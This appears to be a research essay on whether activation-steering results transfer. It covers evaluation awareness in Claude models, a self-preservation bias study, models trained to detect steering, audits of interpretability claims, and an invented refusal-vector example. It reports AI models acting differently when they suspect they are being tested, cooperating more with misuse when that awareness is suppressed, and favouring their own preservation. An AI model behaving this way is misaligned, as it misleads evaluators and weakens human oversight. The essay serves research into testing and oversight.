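Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes two interpretations Anthropic gave of a similar result for Claude Opus 4.6. One is that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. The other is that considering whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it would still do this after release. If so, steering removes a safeguard the released model would have, and the steered test overstates the risk. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be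 hard to find out which is right.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, in which another model plays out risky scenarios. The rate was about 0.3%, or seven of roughly 2,700 turns, in ordinary coding sessions inside the company. This supports the assumption that evaluation awareness is less common in real use. But the second interpretation concerns attempts at misuse, and Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in high-stakes situations than in ordinary coding.

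Outside researchers have run related tests on open models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a model favours its own preservation. Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to suppress evaluation awareness left this rate almost unchanged, while steering to increase awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. Words that indicate awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered responses, so there may have been little to suppress. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models on both evaluation datasets and real user conversations, which lets researchers study the target setting as well as the source.

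Steering might also give the model a new cue. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers fine-tuned seven models to report when they were being steered. Detection reached 95.5% on concepts absent from the training data, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. Because these models were trained to detect steering, the result doesn't show that an ordinary model notices it, but developers can't assume that steering is invisible to the model.

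### Results from an earlier version of the model

Anthropic ran its steering experiments on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and with slightly different audit scenarios, so relying on the results requires a further assumption that they carry over. Anthropic used three vectors, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. It built each vector from matched pairs of prompts and subtracted it at all layers, at about the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible.

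The controls were better matched than in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments. They also came from pairs of sentences, but the sentences had neutral content, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse, and had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiments give a reason for caution in assuming that such results hold for the released version. When Anthropic repeated the honeypot test on an earlier snapshot of that model, the same kind of steering caused clearly more misaligned actions than in the final version, and with some vectors the rate exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4. If Mythos Preview followed the same pattern, results from its early version would overstate the effect in the final one, but one model's training history is weak evidence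 for the direction of the error in another.

Developers also reuse interpretability tools across snapshots of a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot and checked that it reconstructed other snapshots' activations with about the same accuracy and number of active features. This is a sensible check for reading activations, but it doesn't show whether subtracting a feature changes behaviour by the same amount in each snapshot. Testing that would require steering each one.

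### Two audits of published claims

Research papers can also claim more than their experiments establish. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens, using a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They assigned each claim and the method behind it to one of Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual). A claim has a gap if its wording belongs to a higher level than its method. For example, "the model encodes X" counts as a level-three claim in their scheme, so it has a gap of two levels if the only evidence is a probe.

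Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Gaps were as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the annotations under human oversight. Joshi and colleagues checked 43 claims against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. They then had seven language models classify all the claims again using the same instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% this time. Agreement on the level of the claims was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

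The result also depends on how one reads a few common words. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the share fell to 47.0%. Their instructions to annotators put "encodes" on the third level, but their checklist for authors puts it on the first. The sample was not stratified, and they have not published the list of papers. "About half" is therefore a rough description of how these papers are worded, and Joshi and colleagues stress that it does not measure how many findings are wrong.

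Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. One such assumption is that a patch does not open an otherwise unused pathway. The May 2026 version contains a main audit of 10 papers, coded by one person, and an extension to 30 papers, coded by two.

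None of the 10 papers had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three more did so with caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and do not claim that the sample represents the field. Even if the sample had been random, the absence of such a section in all 10 papers would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one.

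The extension adds less than its size suggests. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so it is not surprising that they found no such sections in 30 papers. They judged that 19 to 26 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how one resolves their disagreements. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

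Neither audit counts claims that extend to untested settings. Suppose a paper ablates a head on one template and writes that "ablating this head lowers accuracy on factual recall". The method and the wording are both at the level of intervention, so Joshi and colleagues' score is zero, no matter how far the claim extends beyond the template. Their checklist does ask authors what they varied and where the claim stops applying. Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if the assumptions fail. An author could do all of this without naming a target setting.

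### What a test of carry-over has to contain

A claim that an intervention carries over needs a test with these parts:

- A named source and target, each with its inputs, task, metric and model.
- A layer and strength fixed before anyone looks at the target's test results. If the tester tunes them on the target, success shows only that the direction carried over.
- An intervention built in the target itself, with the same care, as the yardstick.
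- Random vectors and label-shuffled vectors of the same length as controls. To make a label-shuffled vector, one swaps the positive and negative labels at random and repeats the original procedure.
- Results for each input, including the share of inputs on which the effect goes the wrong way.
- An interval for the transfer ratio. One can resample the target's prompts many times and recompute both effects on each sample. If the native effect is not clearly different from zero, there is no useful ratio to report.

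A label-shuffled vector is a stricter control than a random direction because it is computed from real differences between activations, while a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions mostly lies where activations hardly vary. The tester needs many shuffles because a single shuffled vector can lie close to the original direction, with either sign. If every pair of examples differs by exactly (1, 0), each shuffled vector is a multiple of (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the tester can see that the labels matter only by averaging over shuffles.

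Here is an invented case in which the average passes and the results for individual inputs do not. A developer carries a refusal vector to a new model and tests it on 200 harmful requests. The effects are changes in the logit difference between refusing and complying:

| Kind of request | Number | Native vector | Carried vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 140 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Hidden in a quoted document | 60 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
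| All requests | 200 | +1.0 | +0.94 |

The carried vector's average effect is $0.7 \times 1.6 + 0.3 \times (-0.6) = 0.94$, so the transfer ratio is 0.94. The standard deviation of its effects is about 1.01, so the standard error is $1.01/\sqrt{200} = 0.071$. Since the native effect is the same on every request, the 95% interval for the ratio is $0.94 \pm 0.14$, or 0.80 to 1.08. If the developer had decided in advance to accept any vector whose interval stayed above 0.75, this one would pass. Comparing it with random and shuffled vectors whose effects are near zero would give no reason to doubt it either.

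Yet the carried vector makes the model less likely to refuse on 30% of the requests, while the native vector does so on none. If half of the requests after release came in quoted documents, the ratio would fall to 0.5. If more than 73% came that way, the average effect would be negative. The developer could see this from the 200 individual results without collecting more data.

Tests of evaluation awareness need a different standard of comparison, because the target is how an unsteered model behaves in real use. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently under evaluation. An experimenter could compare such a model's steered responses to test prompts with its unsteered responses to the same prompts with the test cues removed. If the responses agreed on each prompt, that would support the assumption that steering reproduces real-use behaviour in that model.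 However, a model that learned to react to a cue in special training may be easier to steer than one that came to react to such cues in ordinary training.
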